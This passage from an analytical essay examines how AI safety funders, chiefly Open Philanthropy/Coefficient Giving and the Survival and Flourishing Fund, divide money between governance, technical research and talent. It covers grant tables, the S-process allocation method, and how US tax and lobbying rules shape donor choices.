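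The budget grew unevenly. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* fits a straight line to the annual totals from 2015 to 2021 and finds an average rise of $9.3 million a year. But the line explains only 42% of the variation, and with seven data points the trend could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Large multi-year grants partly cause the unevenness. In 2021 the Center for Human-Compatible AI got about $11 million to spend over five years, and all of it counts towards the 2021 total.

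Spending on talent was smaller and steadier. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists between $1 million and $2.3 million for each class from 2019 to 2022, or $7.5 million in total.

### Which policies would help?

Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the governance programme, explained in 2020 why he found it hard to choose policies to support. He was unsure whether tighter regulation would help or harm (the sign uncertainty described earlier), and he had the same doubt about speeding up AI development in general. Faster growth might make politics more cooperative, but it might also leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems.

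This doubt affected which grants he could make. Open Philanthropy traditionally used a "100x bar" for the benefit it wanted from each dollar. In his numerical example, uncertainty about whether a grant would help or harm halved its expected benefit, so a grant that would otherwise have scored 150 would score 75 and miss the bar, even though it would still do more good than harm on average.

He had no concrete list of policies at that point, because his expectations about their effects were still changing. His programme concentrated on four kinds of work:

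- research on how AI might develop and which goals would help, for example at GovAI;
- research and advocacy for the few goals he already thought were good;
- field-building, such as scholarships and careers advice;
- advice and training for governments and companies, for example through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Wilson Center, two Washington think tanks.

The list included advocacy, but only for goals that had passed his test. His example was better methods for ensuring that advanced AI systems behave as intended, along with wider awareness of how difficult this is. Much of that is technical research, so the governance programme had a reason to fund it even though he doubted most policies. He also had few people to fund, because not many who worked on AI governance shared his focus on transformative AI.

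In 2021 he still doubted that anyone knew which policies would help. By 2023 he had published twelve ideas for US policy that he tentatively favoured. They included licences for developers of the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, and compulsory reporting of some AI incidents. This is the clearest change in the funder's estimate of the value of governance work, because work on a policy can't meet a funding bar until the policy seems more likely to help than harm.

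By 2025 the funder was willing to name specific bills as examples of valuable work. Berger and Oehlsen list California's SB 53 and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan federal proposal, though they say Coefficient has not funded everything on their list. They are typically sceptical of regulation that wouldn't reduce the worst risks, and often think rules aimed at smaller harms are too restrictive.

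The change of view seems to have affected grants slowly. Late in 2024 a member of the governance team wrote that most of the funder's money for AI risk had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, rather than to advocacy for particular measures. The reason was continuing uncertainty about how large the risk is, which dangers are worst and what would reduce them. The same person said the AI teams spend almost no time on advocacy themselves, but fund groups that develop and promote their own ideas and sometimes campaign for nearly opposite policies. Two equally strong opposing campaigns may cancel out, in which case the money does good only if the argument between them leads to a better policy.

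### The grants by year

Berger and Oehlsen divide the funder's work into visibility (finding out what AI systems can do), safeguards and capacity, rather than into governance, technical research and talent. Policy and technical work both appear under safeguards, and a model evaluation counts as visibility whether a regulator or a laboratory uses it.

In the table below, research on AI systems counts as technical; policy research, advocacy and policy training count as governance; and other training counts as talent. Multi-year grants count in full in the year of the award, and fellowships count in the year of the class. The technical figures for 2022 to 2024 come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outsider's attempt to sort the grants database in a few hours. "At least" marks a sum of only the grants that can be identified individually, so the true figure could be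 much higher.

| Year | Total | Technical | Governance | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | no figure | $62M without evaluations | at least $2.9M | at least $1.8M |
| 2023 | about $46M | $43M without evaluations | no figure | at least $0.2M |
| 2024 | $168M | $28M for part of the year | at least $3M | no figure |
| 2025 | $351M | over $150M | at least $25M | at least $28.9M |
| 2026 | over $1B expected | at least $240M | no figure | no figure |

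The rows don't add up to their totals because the figures come from people who defined AI safety differently. In 2023, for example, technical work apart from evaluations accounts for all but $3 million of the total, which is too little to cover evaluations and all of governance. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* also includes forecasting and some field-building in its technical figures, because it first separated policy from everything else and then sorted the rest, mostly by title.

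A grant's title can be misleading. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* covers two grants totalling $1.17 million that can be identified as AI policy grants only from the description. Talent grants are also easy to miss because the funder often files them outside its AI category. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* and Longterm Wiki's *ERA* reproduce two grants worth $3.4 million together, one for a technical training course and the other for research fellowships on AI risk. The funder filed both under capacity building for catastrophic risks, so a download of only the AI grants would omit them. The rest of the talent figure for 2025 is the grant to BlueDot.

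The governance figure for 2025 consists of grants to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, GovAI, Global Shield, Training for Good and two other groups. Those two are counted at $1 million each, though they are known to have received more. The figure excludes RAND's grant, which could be large.

The technical figure for 2026 is the sum of three awards: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute. According to Manifund, none of these awards appears in the public lists. Those lists totaled $287 million for the year by autumn, so the three missing awards together almost equal the listed total.

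Coefficient handed its career-transition programme to BlueDot in September 2026, so its own grants will no longer include those to people changing careers. The talent column could therefore shrink even if the field spends more on training.

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* is a shorter list, with 25 grants, and can be classified more completely. The grants are undated, but four of their titles mention 2025, and the list seems to come from early that year.

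| Type of work | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 8 | $14.1M | 50% |
| Research on AI trends | 2 | $7.7M | 28% |
| Technical | 11 | $4.7M | 17% |
| Talent | 4 | $1.4M | 5% |

Governance received three times as much as technical research in this list, the reverse of what the totals for the year suggest. One technical grant has no listed amount, but it would have to be very large to close the gap. The trends row consists of general support for Epoch AI and a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Counting it as technical would raise the technical share to 45%, while counting it as governance would raise the governance share to 78%.

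The list also includes a second grant with "advocacy" in its title, $580,236 to Good Ancestors Policy. Like the Global Shield grant that came up in the dispute over 158 grants, it was for advocacy on catastrophic risks in general. Twenty-five grants are too few to represent a year, but they show how a donor who checked the database in a particular month could reasonably have concluded that Open Philanthropy mainly funded governance.

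### Too few grantmakers

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that technical funding, excluding evaluations, fell 83%, from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks received about two-thirds of the 2024 money, mostly through a call for work on testing language models. The analysis raises the concern that evaluations will reveal when dangerous systems appear without preventing anyone from building them.

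Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new technical grantmaking team at the funder, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had left technical grants "too bottlenecked" over the previous year or two. He attributed the shortage partly to trouble hiring people with the right technical background. He added that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

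These two reasons have different implications for other donors. If Open Philanthropy lacked only staff, another donor could have funded the good technical projects it left unfunded. If few projects were ready, another donor would also have struggled to find some to fund. Favaloro gave both reasons but didn't say how much each contributed.

His explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Ajeya Cotra had been the only person working mainly on technical research grants, and she began making them in November 2022. The peak year was almost over by then, so other staff must have approved most of its grants, and a shortage of specialists alone can't explain the fall that followed. Part of the fall may come from large multi-year grants bunching together. The size of the fall is also doubtful, because Coefficient now reports $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2024,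 six times the $28 million that the analysis found for technical work that year.

The new team soon spent much more. It opened a $40 million call for technical proposals in 2025, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for trainee grantmakers, says the team made over $150 million in grants that year. If good projects had been severely scarce, the team could hardly have increased its giving so fast without lowering its standards. Staff time seems more likely to have been the tighter limit, though the number of technical groups was also growing.

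One of those groups shows how long a project can take to become ready for a large grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus, an alignment research group, started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people who give away money through Manifund. Open Philanthropy later gave Timaeus $1.6 million for operating expenses, and Timaeus then merged with Resolution, which got the $160 million grant. Manifund uses this example to raise money for similar small grants, so it has chosen a success. But even with more staff, Open Philanthropy could not have made Timaeus a large grant in 2022, because the group didn't exist yet.

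The team still uses its 2015 criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. According to the MATS advertisement, trainees may write assessments against these criteria and interview outside experts for projects that grantmakers want to start themselves. The criteria may be used less for governance applications. Green-Lowe, whose lobbying group lost its funding, complained in his series of posts that AI safety funders judge most governance applications informally, without set criteria.

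### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations went to Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, which made the final decision. For years it accepted nearly all of them. By late 2024, Good Ventures had stopped funding some organisations and areas, and Open Philanthropy had begun looking for other donors to replace it.

The best-documented limit was on right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. According to the governance team member, Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of this work, though the boundary was unclear and could change. Good Ventures still funded work that involved Republicans, including Horizon's fellows, and Open Philanthropy recommended conservative groups to other donors. Open Philanthropy considered policy work for conservative audiences especially urgent because most people in AI governance leaned left.

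Other gaps were less political. A policy group outside the United States may look more credible with local funding. Some organisations prefer a donor without Open Philanthropy's past or present links to AI companies and certain grantees.

A critic thought these limits did a lot of damage. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, and said the other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy sent them. If so, a refusal from Good Ventures usually left a project without money. The team member rejected the 95% figure, particularly for governance, and the critic admitted that he knew less about that part of the portfolio. The team member also said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for conservative AI policy, but that years of searching had turned up only a few groups good enough to fund.

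Both could be right. Founders who hear that the largest donor won't fund conservative work are less likely to start a conservative group, so few turn up in a search. The earlier shortage of money would then have partly caused the shortage of projects. A public commitment to fund a set number of conservative groups would help test this. If fear of rejection had been keeping good applicants away, more of them should then apply.

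After giving the Center for AI Safety $4 million in April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it a $1.87 million "exit grant", enough for about another year of operations. The centre did research and field-building as well as advocacy, and its political arm sponsored SB 1047. The grant description gives no reason for the exit, and the funder's staff say that most outside guesses about their refusals are wrong, so this one refusal is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid a controversial lobbying campaign.

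Some outsiders expected new donors to fill the gaps. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* suggested that giving early could be especially valuable, because the most pressing gaps would probably be better covered within a couple of years. One of the new donors it named, the Navigation Fund, had announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money doesn't seem to have arrived. Moskovitz has since given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, where outside evaluators recommend the grants, so Coefficient's list no longer covers all of his AI safety giving.

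### The expansion of 2026

Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for increasing its funding from $168 million in 2024 to more than $1 billion in 2026. First, many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected, potentially within a few years. The head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grantmaking also expects it sooner than before, largely because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and daily personal use of AI. In 2016, Coefficient considered a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years enough to justify entering the field. Second, Coefficient expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money.

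Shorter timelines are a reason to put more value on work done now, but they don't obviously favour either governance or technical research. Coefficient also hedges on timelines. Claire Zabel's team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams spread their grants across different timelines.

The way Coefficient is growing favours technical work in dollar terms. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. It encourages strong grantees to ask for more money for computing power and for salaries that can compete with AI companies, and a laboratory can spend far more on these than a policy institute can. So even if Coefficient thought a good laboratory and a good policy institute were equally valuable, it would probably give the laboratory the larger grant.

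Epoch AI was also awarded $68 million over three years, more than twice what it had received over the previous four. It is now expanding its work on the economics of AI. Muehlhauser was one of the two grantmakers who recommended the renewal, so it would count as governance if grants were sorted by who recommended them, though Epoch mainly produces data that both researchers and officials use.

Coefficient's policy announcements have mostly been about staff. An earlier edition of the Manifund digest shows it hiring for US AI policy roles in Washington in the summer, and by September it had hired Caleb Watney to lead that work. Coefficient hasn't said how much money he will have. His appointment shows that it wants to do more in Washington, but it may have hired him because it values policy more or because it finally found someone suitable.

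Politics also affects how Coefficient invests. In October 2026 it said that it and Good Ventures would, by default, donate all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that nobody can claim Coefficient's policy grants serve its own financial interests. The charity says the investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. If many of them go to companies that do technical safety work, counting only grants will understate Coefficient's funding for that work.

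### Do the totals include policy grants?

It is unclear whether Coefficient's totals for 2024 and 2025 include policy funding. Coefficient describes them as commitments for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which excludes policy if taken literally. But in the same statement it presents Watney's appointment and the Epoch grant as part of the same expansion, so it could be using "fieldbuilding" loosely. "Security" is also ambiguous, because one grant in that area paid for a project on protecting AI systems from theft, led by two people at Oxford's school of government.

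The public lists don't settle it either. Coefficient's two relevant funds add up to $409 million for 2025, $58 million more than the $351 million in its statement. The difference could be policy grants or grants from the broader fund that are unrelated to AI, and some large AI grants are missing from the lists. It is also unclear what the $1 billion for 2026 covers, because Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks, while Coefficient reports its biosecurity grants separately.

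If the $351 million total for 2025 includes policy, governance received between 7% and 49% of it. The lower figure counts only identifiable governance grants. The upper figure is the $172 million left after subtracting $29 million in identifiable talent grants and the minimum of $150 million for technical work. If the total excludes policy, governance's minimum share is still about 7% of the larger total, but there is no upper limit. Coefficient may therefore have spent about as much on governance as on technical research, or only a small fraction of that.

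### Can other donors copy the split?

Coefficient, the largest funder, often couldn't move money freely enough between governance and alignment for the last dollar spent on each to do equal good. Its budget is therefore not reliable evidence of where money does the most good, though some donors treat it that way.

In the earlier example, a funder thinks k for technical work is four times k for governance, so it wants to spend $400 million on technical work and $100 million on governance. If its technical staff have time to assess only $150 million in grants, the other $250 million goes unspent. By the funder's own estimates, the next dollar would then do 2.7 times as much good in technical work as in governance, provided a donor could find the projects that the staff had no time to assess. A donor who sees only the budgets of $150 million and $100 million might wrongly conclude that the funder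 thinks technical work is 1.5 times as valuable overall, and that the next dollar would do equal good on either side.

A political limit can hide value on the governance side in the same way. If Good Ventures won't fund certain conservative groups, those groups' small budgets are weak evidence of how good the staff think they are. An independent donor could then do unusually well by funding the best of them, as long as the staff are wrong that so few exist.

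The growth in Coefficient's total budget from $168 million to $1 billion also isn't evidence by itself that Coefficient has changed its mind about governance or technical work. If the constants stay the same and nothing else limits spending, a funder whose budget grows sixfold should spend six times as much on each.

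## Why do other funders divide their money differently?

Other funders have different limits from Coefficient's, and some disagree with it about what works. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes enough about its grants for outsiders to see how its method affects how it divides its money. Most of that money has come from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chooses its grants with the S-process, where "S" stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. Evaluators called recommenders read the applications, and each draws a marginal value curve for every applicant, as participants in Lightcone Commons do. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct more of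 his money.

The simulation then repeats three steps until the budget runs out:

1. It picks the recommender whom Tallinn most wants to direct the next slice of money.
2. It gives that slice to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves.
3. It moves down both curves, so that the next slice counts for less.

The recommenders discuss the results, revise their curves and run the simulation again. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

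Suppose there is $400,000 for two applicants, a policy group and a training programme. Recommender A likes both, and recommender B sees no value in the policy group.

| Slice of $100,000 | Policy, A's value | Policy, B's value | Training, A's value | Training, B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Second | 8 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Third | 6 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

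If A decided alone, A would give $300,000 to the policy group and $100,000 to the training programme. B alone would give all $400,000 to training. If they take turns, A gives both of A's slices to policy and B gives both of B's to training, so each applicant gets $200,000.

Averaging their values would instead give all the money to training, because the training programme's four slices would score 8.5, 7, 6 and 5, and the policy group's first slice only 4.5. Taking turns protects projects that one person values highly and another dismisses. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), this is intentional, and the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about.

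This is a drawback when a project might do harm. B's zeros could mean that B thinks the policy group is useless or that it is dangerous, and the result would be the same. SFF lets recommenders publicly disown a grant, but the grant can still go ahead. SFF also simulates an average recommender, which directed about a tenth of the 2025 money, so broad agreement has some influence.

### Where the money went

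SFF doesn't sort its grants into governance and technical work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists every recipient, as the 2024 announcement does, and a count by each recipient's main activity gives this split:

| Main activity | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | $7.7M (41%) | $12.8M (37%) |
| Close to governance | $1.7M (9%) | $5.6M (16%) |
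| Technical | $2.4M (13%) | $5.3M (15%) |
| Talent | $0.7M (4%) | $2.1M (6%) |
| Mixed, or outside AI safety | $6.5M (34%) | $8.5M (25%) |

The second row covers the same four groups in both years. The AI Futures Project writes forecasts, the Tarbell Center trains journalists, Palisade Research demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) now does much more advocacy than before. Someone else would sort a few recipients differently, but even without these four groups, governance received 2.4 times as much funding as technical work in 2025.

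Tallinn's stated priorities help explain this. He wants to restrict AI development through data-centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with a veto, and off-switches. Most of these need a law or an international agreement. He also lists constructive uses of AI, such as healthcare and tools that assist human intelligence, along with safety specifications and controls built into hardware. One critic objects that most of the restrictions are too complicated, leave loopholes for companies, and lack public legitimacy and an established way to enforce them. If the critic is right, funding these restrictions has a lower k than Tallinn thinks.

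Hardware controls need engineers as well as policymakers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists a separate 2024 round that gave $4.1 million to "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", features of AI chips that could prove or enforce limits on how people use them. Counting that money as technical work would nearly triple the 2024 technical total, although its purpose is largely to make governance possible.

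The choice of recommenders also affects where the money goes. In 2025 the three people on the Freedom Track, which SFF set up to find ways of avoiding concentrated power, directed $14.0 million, though SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. The six people on the Main Track directed $15.0 million, so each Freedom Track recommender directed nearly twice as much on average. MIRI got $1.56 million from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. Two of the Main Track's recommenders lead MIRI and may have recused themselves, so part of that gap may not reflect the Main Track's opinion of MIRI.

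### The next $15 million

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also published something closer to a marginal estimate than almost any other funder has. After its 2025 round, it simulated what would happen with another $5 million and another $15 million, and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The table compares the original round with the next $5 million and the $10 million after that.

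| Recipient | Share of original round | Share of next $5M | Share of following $10M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund (lobbying) | 2.2% | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| GovAI (policy research) | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| METR (testing AI systems) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| MATS (training researchers) | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The AI Policy Institute was the second-largest recipient in the original round, with $1.6 million, but the list shows at most $70,000 for it out of the next $15 million. A donor who copied the original round's proportions would have given it far more additional money than SFF's own recommenders favored. The last column is less reliable than the others because Tallinn had only said how much he would defer to each recommender for the first $5 million, and SFF extrapolated from there.

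These lists are useful to other donors because SFF's applicants could use far more money than it has. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a recommender in several rounds, recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but that by 2025 there were more good ones than the round could support. SFF's main rounds grew from about $19 million in 2021 to $35 million in 2025, so under logarithmic returns the next dollar should have lost nearly half its value. If Mowshowitz is right, it may have gained value instead, because the number of good projects grew faster than the money.

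Tallinn's total giving didn't depend only on the quality of applications either. He had pledged to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, which came to $42 million for 2024. He gave $51 million, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025). A lower ether price could have reduced the minimum even if the value of AI safety work hadn't changed.

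### Funders with narrower aims

Schmidt Sciences is a science foundation, and its AI safety programme pays for academic research. In 2025 the programme made 27 grants totalling $10 million, or about $370,000 each. The foundation's wider AI portfolio mostly aims to make AI useful and more capable. A foundation set up to fund science would be unlikely to pay for a lobbying campaign even if it thought the campaign was worth more than another laboratory grant, so the way Schmidt Sciences divides its money is weak evidence of the marginal value of governance.

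Macroscopic, the Swiss non-profit, has different goals within AI safety. It concentrates on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AI systems. Someone who mainly worries about an AI takeover would give much of that work a lower k than Macroscopic does.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, specialised in small grants, typically $5,000 to $200,000, for individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Small grants suit research and training better than most advocacy, because a researcher can work alone for six months on a stipend, but one person with the same money can't do much to get a bill through Congress. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it can't recommend money for individuals unless an organisation sponsors them. The two funds could therefore have made very different grants even if they agreed on what mattered.

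Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. It designs a giving strategy for each and recommends grants, so its overall split depends partly on what its clients want. It also runs its own funds, including one that took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Longview's case for the pooled fund is that its staff can fill strategic gaps, pay for urgent projects within days, and investigate grants that small donors have no time to assess.

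Longview directed more than twice as much money in 2025 as in 2024. The total on its website then rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. That $177 million increase in six months makes its $200 million target for the year look low, unless the website total includes causes other than AI. As with Coefficient, growth alone doesn't show whether the next dollar would help more in governance or alignment.

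### What the law allows

Tax law affects the governance side more than the technical side. A 501(c)(3) charity can do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. Private foundations can give to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group, but only for non-partisan work. They must also follow a procedure called expenditure responsibility, which includes checking the recipient beforehand and getting reports on how it spent the money. Most foundations avoid this work by giving only to charities. Most corporate matching programmes and donor-advised funds, where a donor takes the tax deduction now and chooses the recipients later, also can't do much for lobbying groups.

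US charities can spend a fair amount on lobbying despite the legal limit. Under section 501(h) of the tax code, a charity can choose to have its lobbying measured by spending. It may then spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its annual budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that, and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity with a $5 million budget could therefore spend $400,000 on lobbying, more than the CAIS Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), spent in all of 2025. A foundation can give general support to such a charity as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying.

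Concern about reputation probably stops more grants than the law does. Coefficient can legally fund 501(c)(4) groups and has done so at least once, but it is careful about political work that might embarrass its donors or make enemies. Some advocacy groups with full charity status are also short of money, which suggests that large funders' dislike of advocacy is part of the problem. Individuals have fewer colleagues and grantees to protect. They can also legally give any amount to a 501(c)(4), although the law limits what they can give directly to candidates.

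### What the tax deduction is worth

A gift to a charity costs a US donor less than the same gift to a lobbying group, because the charitable gift is tax-deductible. Two rules that took effect in 2026 under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act reduce the difference. Donors who itemise can deduct only the part of their total giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, and each dollar they deduct saves them at most 35 cents in tax, even if they pay tax at 37%.

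A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a charity gets no deduction for the first $25,000. The other $975,000 saves the donor tax at 35%, or $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750 after tax. The rate is 35% because the law cancels 2/37 of a top-rate donor's itemised deductions. That leaves $922,297 of this deduction, which saves the same $341,250 at the top rate of 37%.

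For the same personal cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). Each of those dollars would have to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar to the charity. Smaller gifts have a lower hurdle:

| Total gifts to charity that year | Real cost | How much better a 501(c)(4) dollar must be |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $25,000 | Equal |
| $100,000 | $73,750 | 1.36 times |
| $1,000,000 | $658,750 | 1.52 times |

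Someone who has already given $25,000 to other charities has reached the floor, so each further dollar costs them 65 cents and the hurdle rises to 1.54. If an employer matches gifts to charities dollar for dollar, the hurdle for the million-dollar gift doubles to about 3. State income tax can raise the hurdle further, and capital gains tax complicates the comparison for donors who give shares.

By headcount, governance as a whole is 1.3 or 1.4 times as neglected as technical work, which is below the hurdle of 1.5 if the constants are equal. Advocacy is 7.8 times as neglected by the same count, well above the hurdle. The hurdle applies only to gifts outside the charity system, since a donor can fund GovAI or another policy charity with the full deduction.

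### Why each funder needs to know what the others will do

In the S-process example, A valued the training programme's first $100,000 at 7 and the policy group's third $100,000 at 6. If A had decided alone, A would have funded the training. Once B had funded it, A's next $100,000 did more good at the policy group. Funders who never meet also have to consider what others will fund, and legal limits make some of those others easier to predict.

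Suppose a foundation and an individual donor each have $1 million. The foundation can fund only charities, while the donor can fund anyone. With $1 million, a charity's training programme could do 9 units of good, a lobbying group that isn't a charity could do 6, and the foundation's next-best charity could do 4. If the donor funds the training programme, the foundation funds its next-best charity, and together they do 13 units of good. If the donor funds the lobbying group and the foundation funds the training programme, they do 15.

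The donor should therefore choose lobbying, even though it does less good per dollar than training, because lobbying only has to produce more than the 4 units from the foundation's fallback. This assumes the foundation then funds the training. If the foundation saves its money instead, lobbying produces 6 units, while funding the training would have produced 9.

Some of SFF's grants look consistent with this reasoning. SFF cut its grant to MATS from $639,000 in 2024 to $289,000 in 2025, although the round as a whole nearly doubled. MATS also received nearly $40 million from Coefficient in 2025, so SFF's money had become much less important to it. Over the same two rounds, SFF raised its grant to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, from $518,000 to $777,000. The think tank was reportedly one of the groups affected when Good Ventures withdrew from some conservative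 policy work. The recommenders may have had other reasons, such as a change in how they rated the two groups.

When funders rely on each other, a good project can also end up with nothing, because each funder waits for another to pay. SFF now makes some of its awards as matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors give too. These came to $9.7 million in 2025, or 28% of the round. Most of MIRI's award, $1.39 million, was a matching pledge. SFF does this partly to make applicants look for other donors, because its money was "getting ridiculously contested", as Tallinn wrote in early 2025. Applicants who accepted a pledge scored higher in the simulation, which counted the outside money they would need to raise.

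For the other donor, a match is worth less than it seems, because SFF would otherwise spend the matching money elsewhere. Suppose a group does 10 units of good per $1,000, and SFF's alternative does 8. A $100,000 gift to the group does 1,000 units of good directly. The match brings the group another $100,000, which does 1,000 units of good there instead of 800 elsewhere, so it adds only 200. The donor's gift therefore causes 1,200 units of good, not the 2,000 they would get by counting the full match.

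### Where new money may go

The next donors will have their own limits. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. All four topics could include some policy work, but none obviously includes advocacy. Most of the foundation's wealth is also a stake in OpenAI, so a law that made OpenAI less valuable would leave the foundation with less to give away. It therefore seems unlikely to become a major backer of strict regulation.

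The foundation's money still affects what other donors should do. In the earlier example with equal constants, the next governance dollar is four times as valuable as the next technical one. If the foundation gave another $100 million to technical work, the next governance dollar would be five times as valuable. Other donors can't make this adjustment with real numbers until the foundation publishes its list of grants.

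Staff at AI companies may eventually give more than the foundation, since much of the estimated $370 billion in new philanthropic assets depends on the companies' shares. The clearest sign so far of staff political giving is AnthroPAC, a committee funded by voluntary donations from Anthropic employees. It accepts at most $5,000 per person each year, so even 2,000 people giving the maximum would raise $10 million a year, less than a tenth of what the industry committee Leading the Future has.

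Much larger sums could go through donor-advised funds, which suit people who want a deduction in the year they sell their shares. Most of the money in such a fund can go only to charities. An employee who puts $10 million into one and keeps $1 million in cash for giving would usually do best to use the fund for research, training and policy charities and save the cash for lobbying groups. If most employees put everything they plan to give into these funds, the new money will widen the funding gap between research and lobbying, whatever the donors believe about the two.

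The tax floor works slightly in the other direction. Someone who makes $20 million in the year of a share sale gets no deduction for the first $100,000 of gifts, so they can give that much to a lobbying group without losing a deduction. If 1,000 employees did this, lobbying groups would receive $100 million, over 300 times what the CAIS Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025. The groups would then face the shortage of experienced people that already limits the rest of the field.
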